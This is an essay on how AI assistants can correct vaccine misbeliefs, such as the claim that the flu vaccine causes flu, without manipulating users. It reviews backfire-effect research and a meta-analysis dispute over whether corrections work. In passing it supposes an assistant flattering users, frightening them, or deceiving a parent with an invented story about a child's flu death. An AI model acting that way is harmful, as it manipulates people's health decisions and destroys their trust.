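# Correcting users' false health beliefs without manipulating them: lessons from research on vaccine hesitancy

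## What vaccine misbeliefs are and how studies measure a change of mind

A vaccine misbelief is a belief about vaccination that the available evidence shows to be false, such as the belief that the flu vaccine gives people flu. Doctors, health agencies and psychologists have tried to correct such beliefs in many ways, including leaflets, scripted conversations in the clinic and chatbots, and have tested a fair number of these in experiments. One aim is to find out whether a correction works, since people can accept it and still turn the vaccine down. Correcting people also raises an ethical question, because some ways of changing a person's mind bypass that person's judgement.

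The same problem now arises at scale with AI assistants, which converse using large language models (programs trained on text to produce text). Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Eighteen percent use them for health information they are uncomfortable talking about, which may well include doubts they would not raise with a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. KFF has also found that people who use AI or social media weekly for health are more likely than others to endorse false vaccine claims. OpenAI says that over 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according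 to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026).

A doctor who tends to frighten patients, or to agree with them too readily, affects one practice, but the same tendency in a widely used model can appear in any conversation about vaccines. If one in a thousand of those 300 million people mentioned a vaccine, that would make 300,000 conversations a week.

### One remark, several possible reasons

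Suppose a parent tells an assistant that their daughter won't be getting the flu vaccine because it gives people flu. The parent's reason is a misbelief. CDC's *Misconceptions About Seasonal Flu and Flu Vaccines* explains that injected flu vaccines contain either killed virus or a single protein from the virus. Neither can cause flu. The nasal spray does contain live virus, but it is weakened so that it will not cause illness. A good correction would probably also explain why people do fall ill soon after vaccination, since that experience makes the myth believable. Other respiratory viruses circulate in the same months, protection takes about two weeks to develop, and some vaccinated people catch flu anyway.

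But the parent may only mean that the vaccine will make the daughter feel unwell. That worry is justified. The CDC, the US public health agency, lists soreness, low-grade fever, headache and muscle aches among the side effects of the injection, usually lasting a day or two. An assistant that dismissed this worry as a myth would be giving the parent false information.

Or the remark may rest on a value. Some parents would rather accept the risk of a winter infection than agree to a medical procedure on a healthy child. CIDRAP's *Pediatrics group recommends flu vaccine for all children 6 months and older* reports that a US paediatricians' group recommends the vaccine for all children from six months. Refusing it goes against professional advice, but that is not a factual error. Facts still matter to the choice, since flu occasionally puts healthy children in hospital and a parent might not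 know that. But facts can't determine how much weight a parent should give to a small risk.

Other parents distrust the agencies that vouch for vaccines. ConsumerAffairs' *2025 Flu Shots and Vaccines* reports a survey in which 14% of US parents had "a lot" of confidence in the CDC or the Food and Drug Administration to ensure that vaccines are safe and effective, while half had little or none. For a parent in that half, "the CDC says so" is hardly a reason to believe a claim. Some parents have a practical obstacle, such as a clinic that closes before they finish work, and mention the myth only because it is easier to say.

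Correcting a misbelief can leave other reasons for not vaccinating unchanged, such as a sore arm, a parent's priorities, distrust or a clinic's opening hours. *Vaccine hesitancy in Brazil* summarises a model that draws similar distinctions, the five-C model, which Betsch and colleagues proposed in 2018. Its five factors are confidence in the vaccine, complacency about the disease, constraints such as poor access, calculation (how far people search for information and weigh drawbacks against benefits) and collective responsibility for protecting others. A false belief could reduce confidence or increase complacency, but it has little to do with constraints.

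Vaccine hesitancy is different from misbelief. It is reluctance or delay in accepting an available vaccine, whether or not a misbelief is the cause. An expert group at the World Health Organization (WHO) originally defined it as delay or refusal, which are behaviours. In 2022 WHO redefined it as "a motivational state of being conflicted about, or opposed to, getting vaccinated". Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *WHO Position Paper Addresses Behavioral and Social Drivers of Vaccine Uptake* explains that the aim was to separate intention from behaviour. Under either definition, a nurse can believe a myth about the flu vaccine and still take it every autumn because the hospital requires it, and a parent with no false beliefs can be hesitant.

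### From belief to vaccination

Studies of corrections measure four kinds of outcome, which form a rough ladder.

| Outcome | What researchers ask or record | The parent in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How true is this statement? | Thinks the vaccine gives people flu |
| Attitude | How good or bad does the vaccine seem overall? | Is against the flu vaccine |
| Intention | How likely are you to get it? | Does not plan to take the daughter |
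| Uptake | Did the vaccination happen? | The daughter goes without |

Each of these is harder to measure than it looks. People hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. KFF's *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think* reports that when Americans were asked about the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than COVID-19 itself, 34% answered "probably false" and 19% "probably true". Correcting such people mostly shifts a leaning. Attitude questions also partly measure belief. CIDRAP's *Annenberg poll shows drop in perceived safety of vaccines* reports that 80% of US adults polled called the flu vaccine safe, down from 83% in 2024, but "safe" is partly a factual judgement and partly a general feeling about the vaccine.

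Measured intention depends on how the question is worded and which answers researchers count as hesitant. A US national survey asked parents of children without a COVID-19 vaccination how likely they were to get one for the child. *Sociodemographic Trends and Correlation between Parental Hesitancy towards Pediatric COVID-19 Vaccines* counted both "probably will not" and "definitely will not" as hesitant, so a parent who moved from "definitely" to "probably" would stay in the same category. The survey relied on parents' reports to measure uptake. Medical records are better evidence where researchers can get them.

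Correcting a person's belief may not change what they intend to do, and a change in intention may not lead to vaccination. In a hypothetical example, 100 parents believe a myth about the flu vaccine, and a correction persuades 40 of them that it is false. The myth was the real obstacle to vaccination for only 20 of those 40. Of those 20, 15 now plan to book an appointment, and 10 keep it. Researchers could truthfully report either that the correction changed 40 minds or that it added 10 vaccinations, but a reader who saw only the first figure would expect far more vaccinations than occurred.

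In real data, effects also shrink from beliefs to attitudes to intentions, although the best summary covers the harm misinformation does, not the good corrections do. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) judged that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller effects on attitudes and, on average, small effects on intentions. In one trial they describe, by Loomba and colleagues, reading five social media posts of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation slightly reduced the number of people in Britain and the United States who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated. There is less evidence on behaviour. A review by Schmid and colleagues, also cited in the statement, found harm to beliefs, attitudes or intentions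 in 49% of studies, but few of the studies measured what people did.

Behaviour can also influence belief. Another analysis that van der Linden and colleagues cite found that people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted their later belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The parent in the example might have decided against the vaccine first and picked up the flu myth afterwards as a justification, in which case correcting the myth would probably do little. Uptake can also rise without any change of belief, for instance when a school offers the vaccine on site. So uptake figures alone are not enough either. *The Case for Assessing the Drivers of Measles Vaccine Uptake* points out that they show which places or groups have low coverage, but not why.

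Timing matters for every measure of a change of mind. A belief score taken two minutes after a correction partly measures whether the person remembers what they just read. Van der Linden and colleagues note that the knowledge people gain from corrections fades, mainly because they forget the correction, and that few fact-checking studies follow people for long.

### How a trial isolates an effect

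The parent may have watched a relative develop a cough three days after a flu vaccination, but this observation includes no comparison with how many people would have developed a cough that week anyway. A randomised trial provides that comparison by using chance to decide who receives the treatment and who joins the control group, which receives something else or nothing. The two groups should therefore be alike on average at the start. If they differ afterwards by more than chance would easily produce, the treatment is the likely cause.

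*Efficacy of a Russian-backbone live attenuated influenza vaccine among children in Senegal* reports a trial in which children received either a live nasal flu vaccine or a placebo. In the following week, 17.1% of the vaccinated children and 16.2% of the placebo group had a runny nose. Coughs were also about equally common, at 9.7% and 9.9%. A parent who saw only the vaccinated children could easily have blamed the vaccine for all of their coughs.

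Comparison with a control group can also confirm a worry. In *Safety, efficacy, and immunogenicity of an inactivated influenza vaccine in healthy adults*, a trial of the injected vaccine in more than 7,600 people, 66% of the vaccine group and 44% of the placebo group reported at least one reaction within about three days. Most of the gap came from sore arms. Tiredness was nearly as common after the placebo (18%) as after the vaccine (20%). Fever was rare but more common after the vaccine. It affected 96 of 3,783 vaccinated people and 55 of 3,828 on placebo, or roughly one extra fever for every 90 people vaccinated.

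Any such difference is an estimate, and a confidence interval shows how precise it is. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of them would contain the true value. The gap in reactions between the two adult groups is 22 percentage points, and the trial's counts give an interval of about 20 to 24. With only 100 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval of about 9 to 35. When an interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, though they may also be compatible with a useful one.

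Trials of corrections use the same design with different measurements. One team might rate belief from 0 to 100 and another from 1 to 7, so researchers convert results to a common unit, the effect size *d*:

*d* = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ spread of scores within the groups

The spread here is the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from their group's average. Suppose belief in the flu myth has a spread of 25 points on a 0–100 scale and a correction achieves *d* = 0.4. The difference is 0.4 × 25 = 10 points, enough to lower an average of 60 to 50. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 66% of the people who did not see the correction believe the myth more strongly than the average person who did. This is a worthwhile change, but many people still believe the myth. A weakness of *d* is that it also depends on how much people in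 the sample differ from one another. In a sample with a spread of only 12.5 points, the same 10-point difference would give *d* = 0.8, so the correction would look twice as strong even though it changed beliefs by the same amount.

A meta-analysis combines many studies into a single estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones, so it is better than any one small trial at detecting a modest effect. But its average can be hard to interpret when the studies measured different outcomes or used different comparison groups.

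That second difference depends on what the control group received. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that parents who use a chatbot to ask about the flu vaccine then rate the myth at 50 on average. Parents who received nothing rate it at 60, parents who read a vague leaflet at 57, and parents who read a clear leaflet explaining what the vaccine contains at 51. The chatbot's effect is then 10 points, 7 points or 1 point, depending on which group the researchers chose as the control. The 10-point effect shows that the chatbot works better than giving parents nothing. The clear leaflet is a much harder test because it provides much of the same information, so the comparison measures what the conversation adds. A health service that already has a good leaflet should care mostly about the 1 point. The vague leaflet is the hardest control to interpret, since the chatbot may have done better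 only because the leaflet was poor.

### Changing a mind and respecting it

None of these measures shows how a change came about. The parent's belief could fall by the same 10 points whether the assistant explained what is in the syringe or made up a story about a local child who died of flu. Judging the method requires looking at what the assistant told the parent.

As a working definition, respecting someone's autonomy means leaving the decision to the person entitled to make it, and helping them make it with accurate information and by their own values. Rational persuasion means influencing someone openly, with reasons and evidence they can examine and reject. Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing or impairing their reasoning, although philosophers disagree about where exactly it begins.

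On this definition, the parent can accept the correction and still refuse the vaccine without the assistant having done anything wrong. That is harder to accept when the person at risk is a child with no say in the matter. The daughter's interests are a good reason for the assistant to state the facts plainly, and perhaps to recommend the vaccine outright, but a much weaker reason to deceive her parent. The parent will go on making her medical decisions for years, and may stop asking the assistant for advice after discovering the deception.

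## The flu-vaccine myth and the backfire effect that failed to replicate

For years, advice on correcting vaccine myths included a warning that a correction could leave people more convinced of the false belief, or less willing to act on the truth, than if nobody had corrected them. Researchers call this the backfire effect. If it were common, an assistant would have a decent reason to say nothing when a parent claims that the flu vaccine gives people flu. The best-known evidence of backfire on vaccination concerns this myth, but later studies have mostly contradicted that evidence.

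The idea spread from research on politics. In a 2010 paper, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. The sample was small, with 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative, according to Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”*. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) point out in *Processing political misinformation* that Nyhan and Reifler found the backfire in 2005, but when they tried again in 2006, the correction moved conservatives towards the truth. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the result changed because the war had become less important to conservatives in between.

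In 2014 they and two colleagues tested messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine in an online trial with 1,759 parents. *Controversies and challenges of vaccination* lists the four messages they compared with a control: evidence that the vaccine does not cause autism, a description of the diseases, pictures of sick children, and a story about an infant who nearly died of measles. None of them made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate. The autism message reduced belief that the vaccine causes autism, but it also lowered the intention to vaccinate among parents with the least favourable views of vaccines.

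### Less belief in the myth, less intention to vaccinate

Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, found the same pattern with flu. They questioned 1,000 US adults in October 2012 as part of a national election survey. At the start, 24% said they were "very" or "extremely" concerned about serious side effects from vaccines in general. Participants were then randomly assigned to read a correction adapted from the CDC's page on misconceptions about flu vaccines, CDC text about the dangers of flu, or nothing. Everyone then said how likely they were to get a flu vaccine that season, how safe they thought it was, and whether it was accurate that "you can get the flu from the seasonal flu vaccine".

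Across the whole sample, 43% called that statement somewhat or very accurate. The correction reduced belief in it, both among people with little concern about side effects (39% in the control group, 27% after the correction) and among those who were worried about them (70% and 51%). But it also lowered the share of worried people who said they were likely to get vaccinated, from 46% to 27%. It had no clear effect on intention among everyone else, and the message about the dangers of flu had no clear effect on either group.

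The correction weakened the worried group's belief that the vaccine causes flu, but it backfired by making them less inclined to get vaccinated. Summaries that cite this study as evidence that facts strengthen false beliefs therefore get the finding backwards.

The estimate was also fragile. Going by the percentages in the paper, it compares roughly 80 worried people in the control group with 70 in the correction group. On the scale of the statistical model, the effect on their intention to get vaccinated was −0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.97 to −0.01, which only just excludes zero. When Nyhan and Reifler asked the same questions again in November, the estimate for the worried group had shrunk to −0.10, but they put little weight on this because people worried about side effects had dropped out at a higher rate.

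Nyhan and Reifler infer that worried people, having lost one reason to avoid the vaccine, thought of others. But the correction also told readers that some people who had the nasal spray reported a runny nose, chills, tiredness, a sore throat or a headache. People already uneasy about side effects may simply have been responding to this information rather than resisting it. The survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

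### Two mechanisms and what they predict

Psychologists have proposed two main reasons why a correction might backfire. According to the worldview account, people argue back when a correction threatens their identity by challenging something they care about, and the effort of finding counterarguments strengthens their original belief. If this is right, backfire should occur mainly among people who are committed to the belief and consider the topic important.

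According to the familiarity account, corrections can backfire because of how memory works. People are somewhat more likely to believe a statement they have seen or heard before because it is easier to process, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. "The flu vaccine does not cause flu" repeats the words "flu vaccine" and "cause flu", so a week later a reader may find the link familiar but have forgotten the "not". If this account is right, backfire should affect people regardless of their politics and grow with time, as the details of the correction fade faster than the sense of having heard the claim. It should be worst when a correction labels a claim false without explaining why.

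Much of the concern about familiarity goes back to one experiment with a CDC flyer on flu vaccination that listed true and false statements side by side. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) write in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* that people who had read such a flyer misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts after 30 minutes, and their attitudes to the vaccine became more negative. The researchers never published the experiment. In *Is there a “backfire effect”?*, Collins quotes a history of the idea by the journalist Daniel Engber, who traces its popularity to a newspaper story about the flyer. Engber also reports that a somewhat similar experiment by the public health researcher Kenzie Cameron in 2009 found no harm from presenting myths alongside facts, but attracted little notice.

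Neither account fits the 2015 flu result very well. If the familiarity account were right, belief in the myth should have risen, but it fell. The original worldview account makes the same wrong prediction for people who were worried. It can fit the result only if they gave up the belief but defended the attitude behind it.

### The replications

Kathryn Haglin repeated the 2015 correction as part of a larger survey about flu vaccines and published the result in 2017. According to PoliSciData's *Why the 'Backfire Effect' on Flu Vaccines Might Not Hold*, the backfire did not recur. However, that summary describes the result as no increase in false beliefs, and Nyhan and Reifler had not found such an increase either. The summary is therefore a poor basis for judging what Haglin's result shows about people's intention to get vaccinated.

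The largest test was on politics. Tom Wood and Ethan Porter recruited more than 10,000 people for five experiments on 52 contentious issues, including Iraq's weapons, and none of the corrections backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) breaks down some of their results by ideology and reports that corrections moved liberals significantly towards the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016) that people responded more readily when a correction embarrassed the other side, but still moved at least some way when it embarrassed their own.

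Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter for another study, which also found no backfire, and Nyhan has conceded that earlier work may have overstated how common and how large the effect is. This research is strong evidence against worldview backfire on factual beliefs. It is less relevant to the 2015 result, which concerned people's intention to get vaccinated, because political facts do not usually involve a decision of that kind.

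Two studies of the familiarity account offer a closer test for vaccines. In *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017) recruited students in Edinburgh and Naples, 120 of whom completed both parts. One group read a booklet that set ten vaccine myths against ten facts. Others saw charts comparing the risks of disease and vaccine, photographs of sick children, or, as a control, unrelated health advice. Immediately afterwards, the booklet group was no more inclined than the control group to believe that vaccines cause autism. A week later, its average on that question had risen by 1.13 points on a five-point scale and was 0.8 points above the control group's. These students were also less willing to vaccinate a future child. Students who had seen the photographs rated serious side effects as more likely than the control group did after a week, by over two points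 on a six-point scale.

The familiarity account predicts a delayed rise, so this was one of the better pieces of evidence for it. But each group had only about 30 students, and a single question measured each outcome.

Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 adults in Britain, using the same materials. They asked seven questions per outcome and took baseline measurements before showing the messages. They also added a group that saw the ten myths labelled as myths, without any facts. If familiarity makes myths more believable, this group should have shown the strongest backfire effect.

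| Outcome | Pluviano and colleagues: myths-and-facts booklet against control | Ecker and colleagues: same booklet against control |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that vaccines cause autism, at once | No clear difference | Lower |
| The same, after a week | Higher | Somewhat lower, not significant after adjustment |
| Reluctance to vaccinate, at once | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| The same, after a week | Higher | No clear difference |

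The adjustment in the table is for the number of comparisons, since making many will turn up some differences by chance. Concern about side effects changed in the same way as belief about autism. No message, not even the bare list of myths, increased misbeliefs or reluctance relative to the control group at either time. Ecker and colleagues also found no backfire when they looked separately at parents and at the third of the sample most hostile to vaccines, or when they reran the analysis with only the original questions.

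With about 76 people per group, this experiment could have missed a small backfire effect. The check on the most hostile third was weaker still, with around 25 per group. But effects as large as those reported in 2017 should have been easy to detect, and the booklet mostly moved beliefs in the opposite direction. Ecker and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that was designed to encourage familiarity backfire. It showed each false claim three times, included older adults and waited up to three weeks, yet corrections reduced belief in every condition.

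### How noisy questions produce apparent backfire

If corrections rarely backfire, the backfire effects that several competent teams reported need explaining. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) attributes them to unreliable measurement. A question is reliable if people who have not changed their minds give much the same answer when asked twice. Many questions about obscure claims are unreliable, either because the wording is confusing or because people have no settled view and more or less guess.

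For example, suppose 90 people all believe the flu myth with a true strength of 5 out of 10, but their survey answers are noisy. In the first survey, a third of them answer 3, a third 5 and a third 7. A correction then lowers everyone's true belief by one point, so in the second survey a third answer 2, a third 4 and a third 6. Each person's second answer is independent of their first.

| First answer | Second answers after a correction | Average change | Second answers with no correction | Average change |
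|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (30 people) | 2, 4 or 6 | +1 | 3, 5 or 7 | +2 |
| 5 (30 people) | 2, 4 or 6 | −1 | 3, 5 or 7 | 0 |
| 7 (30 people) | 2, 4 or 6 | −3 | 3, 5 or 7 | −2 |

The 30 people who first answered 3 now average 4, and 20 of them appear more convinced than before. A researcher who looked only at this row would report a backfire, although the correction worked on everyone. This is regression to the mean: people who score unusually low or high on a noisy measure tend to score closer to the average next time, because their first score was partly luck. The control group shows that these 30 people would have averaged 5 without a correction, so the correction lowered their average by the one point it should have.

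Swire-Thompson and colleagues asked 388 people in one experiment and 532 in another to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, corrected the claims for about half of the participants, and asked everyone again three weeks later. They counted a rise of two points or more as a possible backfire. In the first experiment, about 13% of people who had read a correction showed such a rise on the average claim, compared with 24% of those who had not. No claim in either experiment showed significantly more rises with a correction than without. In the vaccine replication by Ecker and colleagues, 20% of the control group moved in the wrong direction immediately after reading irrelevant advice, compared with 5% of those who read the myths and facts.

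Corrections seemed to backfire more often on claims whose ratings were less reliable. Across the 21 claims, the correlation between reliability and backfire was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. A claim's perceived importance made no clear difference, and stronger prior belief did not make backfire more likely, which counts against the worldview account. Belief in unfamiliar claims rose more often, as the familiarity account would predict, but people also answered questions about those claims less consistently, and 21 claims are too few to separate the effects of familiarity and reliability.

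In an earlier review, the same group found that 81% of reported backfires came from outcomes measured with a single question. Asking several questions helps because random errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, averaging seven answers shrinks the typical error by a factor of √7, or about 2.6.

Regression to the mean cannot explain the 2015 flu result, however, because Nyhan and Reifler compared randomly assigned groups after the message, and regression affects both groups alike. But unreliable questions make group averages less stable, so a small subgroup can show a large difference by luck. This becomes more likely as researchers examine more subgroups. With five independent subgroups and no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Swire-Thompson and colleagues say that, to their knowledge,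 worldview backfire has appeared only in subgroups, and in different ones from study to study.

Nyhan and Reifler did choose their subgroup for a stated reason, and the 2014 trial had a result in the same direction. Chance still seems the most likely explanation, but a real drop in intention to vaccinate among very worried people remains possible.

### Talking about the disease instead

Some researchers took the early backfire results as a reason to leave the myth alone. Horne, Powell and colleagues (2015), in *Countering antivaccination attitudes*, reasoned from a simple model of the decision:

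value of vaccinating = (chance that the vaccine prevents the disease × chance of catching it × benefit of staying healthy) + (chance of a side effect × harm of the side effect)

Rebutting a myth is meant to reduce the harm people expect from a vaccine, a subject on which opponents of vaccination already have firm views. Describing the disease is meant to increase the benefit they expect from vaccination, and might meet less resistance.

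"Countering antivaccination attitudes" measured the vaccine attitudes of US adults online and invited them back the next day, with a final sample of 315. Some read a mother's account of her child's measles, saw pictures of three sick children and read short warnings. Others read evidence that vaccines do not cause autism, and a control group read about an unrelated scientific topic. The disease material improved attitudes by *d* = 0.41 compared with the control and *d* = 0.33 compared with the autism correction. The gain over the control was largest, at *d* = 0.79, in the third of people who had started out most sceptical. The autism correction did not backfire. It slightly reduced belief in the autism link and left general attitudes about the same.

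Sciencer's *Countering antivaccination attitudes* (2015) reworked the published figures and raised several objections. The disease message was longer than the autism correction (344 words against 251) and was the only one with pictures. It also told readers that the vaccine prevents most cases, so its effect may not have come from fear of the disease. The attitude scale mixed opinions with intentions and trust in doctors. By Sciencer's calculation, the choice of message explained under 3% of the variation in how attitudes changed, too little to expect much effect on vaccination. Sciencer emphasizes that longer messages did better, but three messages are thin evidence for that pattern. The pictures and the added claim about effectiveness are more serious problems.

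Horne and colleagues also measured attitudes right after the reading, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted. The other experiments give little support for frightening people. Disease descriptions, pictures and stories did not raise intention to vaccinate in the 2014 trial, nor did the CDC's text on the dangers of flu in the 2015 experiment. Photographs of sick children appeared to do harm in the study by Pluviano and colleagues and made no clear difference in the replication. An assistant can tell a parent what flu does to children, which is relevant and true, but these results don't justify doing so instead of addressing the myth.

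### What an assistant can do with the myth

An assistant can therefore name the flu myth and say plainly that it is false. The parent has just stated the myth, so repeating it adds almost nothing to its familiarity. The assistant should also explain why the myth is false, since the booklet with facts reduced misbeliefs more clearly than the bare list of myths. How large such effects are on average, and which format works best for a correction, is a separate dispute. Listing further myths the parent has not mentioned is harder to justify. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick saw a small backfire with unfamiliar claims in one experiment, although corrections of new claims generally did not backfire.

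Some people may still react badly to a correction. Average results can hide these reactions, and when survey answers are unreliable, researchers cannot tell someone who became more resistant after the correction from someone who answered carelessly the first time.

A more specific risk is that people distrust whoever is correcting them. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports an experiment in which people read a correction from a source they had reason to doubt, without having seen the false claim first. In their written answers, they relied on the claim more than people who had seen no correction. One participant reasoned that if "they" denied that a sports arena had caused the government's deficit, it probably had. The effect did not appear on rating scales in the same experiment, so the finding is uncertain. But a parent who thinks an AI company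 is covering for drug makers might reason the same way.

If a correction disappoints, it will most likely be because the parent accepts it but doesn't change their plans. Ecker and colleagues reduced false beliefs without reducing reluctance, and Horne and colleagues reduced belief in the autism link without improving attitudes. An accurate answer to a parent worried about side effects also has to mention the sore arm and the occasional fever. Nyhan and Reifler, using a correction from the CDC, told readers that trials had found no difference in fever, but the larger trial described earlier found a small increase. Hearing that may make some worried parents less keen on the vaccine, but they would at least be deciding based on accurate information.

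## The dispute over whether correcting science misinformation works

Even if corrections rarely backfire, they may still do very little, as a large 2023 meta-analysis seemed to show for scientific topics. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 205 effect sizes from 74 research reports, with 60,861 participants, and concluded that attempts to debunk science misinformation "were, on average, not successful". The average effect was *d* = 0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.43). They later found mistakes in how they had coded some effect sizes, and the corrected average is 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26).

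The average combines how much corrections reduce false beliefs with a second quantity that has the opposite sign, so it does not measure the reduction alone. Some readers nevertheless took it to mean that corrections do not change beliefs. Giving Compass, a website for donors, published a summary with the line "People believe in the misinformation as much before as after the debunk." If that were true, an assistant would gain nothing by explaining the flu myth to a parent.

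### Two effects in one average

A full experiment on corrections has three groups. One never sees the false claim, another reads it, and a third reads it and then a correction. The correction effect is the difference in belief between the second and third groups, or how far the correction lowers belief. The persistence effect is the difference between the third and first groups, or how much of the false claim's influence remains after the correction. Some experiments instead make the same two comparisons by questioning the same people before the claim, after it and after the correction.

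Suppose people who have never heard the flu myth rate it 30 out of 100 on average, those who read a convincing post about it rate it 70, and those who read the post and then a correction rate it 50. The post raised belief by 40 points. The correction removed 20 of those points, which is the correction effect, and the other 20 remained, which is the persistence effect. Chan and Albarracín gave correction effects a plus sign and persistence effects a minus sign before averaging them. In this example, +20 and −20 average to zero even though the correction worked.

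More generally, if a false claim raises belief by *M* points and a correction removes *C* of them, the persistence effect is *M* − *C* and the average is

[*C* − (*M* − *C*)] ÷ 2 = *C* − *M*/2

This score is zero when the correction removes half of the rise and negative when it removes less, even if it moves people a long way.

| Rise in belief from the false claim | Fall after the correction | Influence left | Average of the two effects |
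|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 80 | 30 | 50 | −10 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | +3 |

The correction in the second row changes belief the most but gets the worst score, because the false claim was so persuasive.

In *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), the behavioural scientist Joe Simmons compares averaging the correction and persistence effects to judging a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect. Simmons separated the two effects using data that Chan and Albarracín had posted online, and found a correction effect of *d* = 0.48 and a persistence effect of −0.39, both clearly different from zero. The combined average was slightly positive largely because the dataset held more correction effects than persistence effects. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 0.05.

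Simmons advises against citing even the separate figures, because the studies differ so much and some of the effect sizes may be invalid. That is reasonable advice about the exact numbers, but the finding that people partly corrected their beliefs seems much more reliable, because so many other experiments support it.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same criticism in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They blamed the null result on "the inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types". They estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation.

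### The authors' defence

Chan and Albarracín answered in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Much of their case depends on defining debunking as falsifying a misconception, not merely reducing belief in it. By that standard, a correction that leaves half of the false belief in place has only half succeeded, and a score of zero means that corrections removed about as much of the belief as they left. It is reasonable to care about the belief that remains, because a parent whose belief in the flu myth falls from 70 to 50 may still skip the vaccine.

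They also point out that they were mainly interested in which conditions make corrections more or less successful, not in the average effect. Their preregistered analyses, the ones they committed to in advance, examined those conditions. Their own institute, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, likewise emphasised the conditions in its announcement, *Research Identifies Factors That Make Correcting Misinformation About Science More Successful*. The 2023 paper did report the correction effect separately, although Simmons notes that the paper did not use that term.

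Combining the two effects made it possible to include experiments that measured only one of them. Only 28% of the experiments measured both, while 45% measured only correction and 27% only persistence, so alternatives such as taking the ratio of one effect to the other would have excluded most of the literature. But because the measurements of correction and persistence come largely from different experiments, the average does not show what share of a false belief a typical correction removes.

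Chan and Albarracín also cite publication bias as a reason to prefer the combined figure. A common check for this bias plots each study's effect against its precision. Small studies scatter widely, but if researchers published everything, the studies should fall about evenly on both sides of the average. The plot of correction effects lacked small studies in which corrections failed, and the plot of persistence effects lacked studies with little persistence. Chan and Albarracín suggest that researchers who study corrections avoid publishing failures, while those who study persistence avoid publishing cases in which little persists. The combined plot was more symmetrical, which they take as a sign that the combined figure is more valid.

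The gap among correction effects is a good reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller than the published one. The symmetry of the combined plot is less persuasive. If leaving out unpublished studies inflates both effects by 0.1, the errors cancel in the average, but each estimate is still wrong by 0.1. The average also doesn't measure how far belief fell.

Chan and Albarracín's interpretation of negative scores is also doubtful. They say a negative value would indicate backfire, but in the second row of the table the average is −10 even though the correction lowered belief by 30 points.

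Chan and Albarracín also disputed the citation count. Butler and colleagues had examined 52 citing papers and put 18 in the group that treated corrections as ineffective. Chan and Albarracín confirmed only six. Most of the papers they removed had described debunking, rather than correction, as unsuccessful. One says that debunking false information is "not only ineffective on average" but can increase the false belief. Few readers of that sentence would guess that corrections had lowered belief by a clear margin. Even a 2025 chapter that Albarracín co-wrote describes the effect of "the correction" in this meta-analysis as not statistically significant, so the six-paper count probably understates the confusion.

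The two sides are now close on the evidence. Chan and Albarracín estimate the correction effect at *d* = 0.39 (interval 0.28 to 0.50). Their estimate is lower than Simmons's 0.48 because they used a statistical model that treats effect sizes from the same study as independent. They write that they never suggested corrections had no effect. Butler and colleagues accept that corrections rarely eliminate the influence of misinformation. Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, who were on opposite sides of this exchange, had both worked on the consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues, which all its authors had to approve. According to that statement, debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them.

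The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Chan and Albarracín see a problem when a correction has a small effect and much of the false belief persists, partly because a small drop in belief may be too little to change attitudes or behaviour. They add that two of their critics, Swire-Thompson and Ullrich Ecker, mostly measure correction in their own experiments, which might make the belief that persists easy to overlook.

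### Why other reviews report larger effects

A correction effect of 0.39 is almost identical to the *d* = 0.40 that Nathan Walter and colleagues found in a 2021 meta-analysis. They combined 24 studies of attempts to correct health misinformation on social media, with 6,086 participants. On the flu-myth scale used earlier, either figure means a fall of about 10 points. Walter's average was much higher than the 2023 figure of 0.19 mainly because his team did not subtract persistence.

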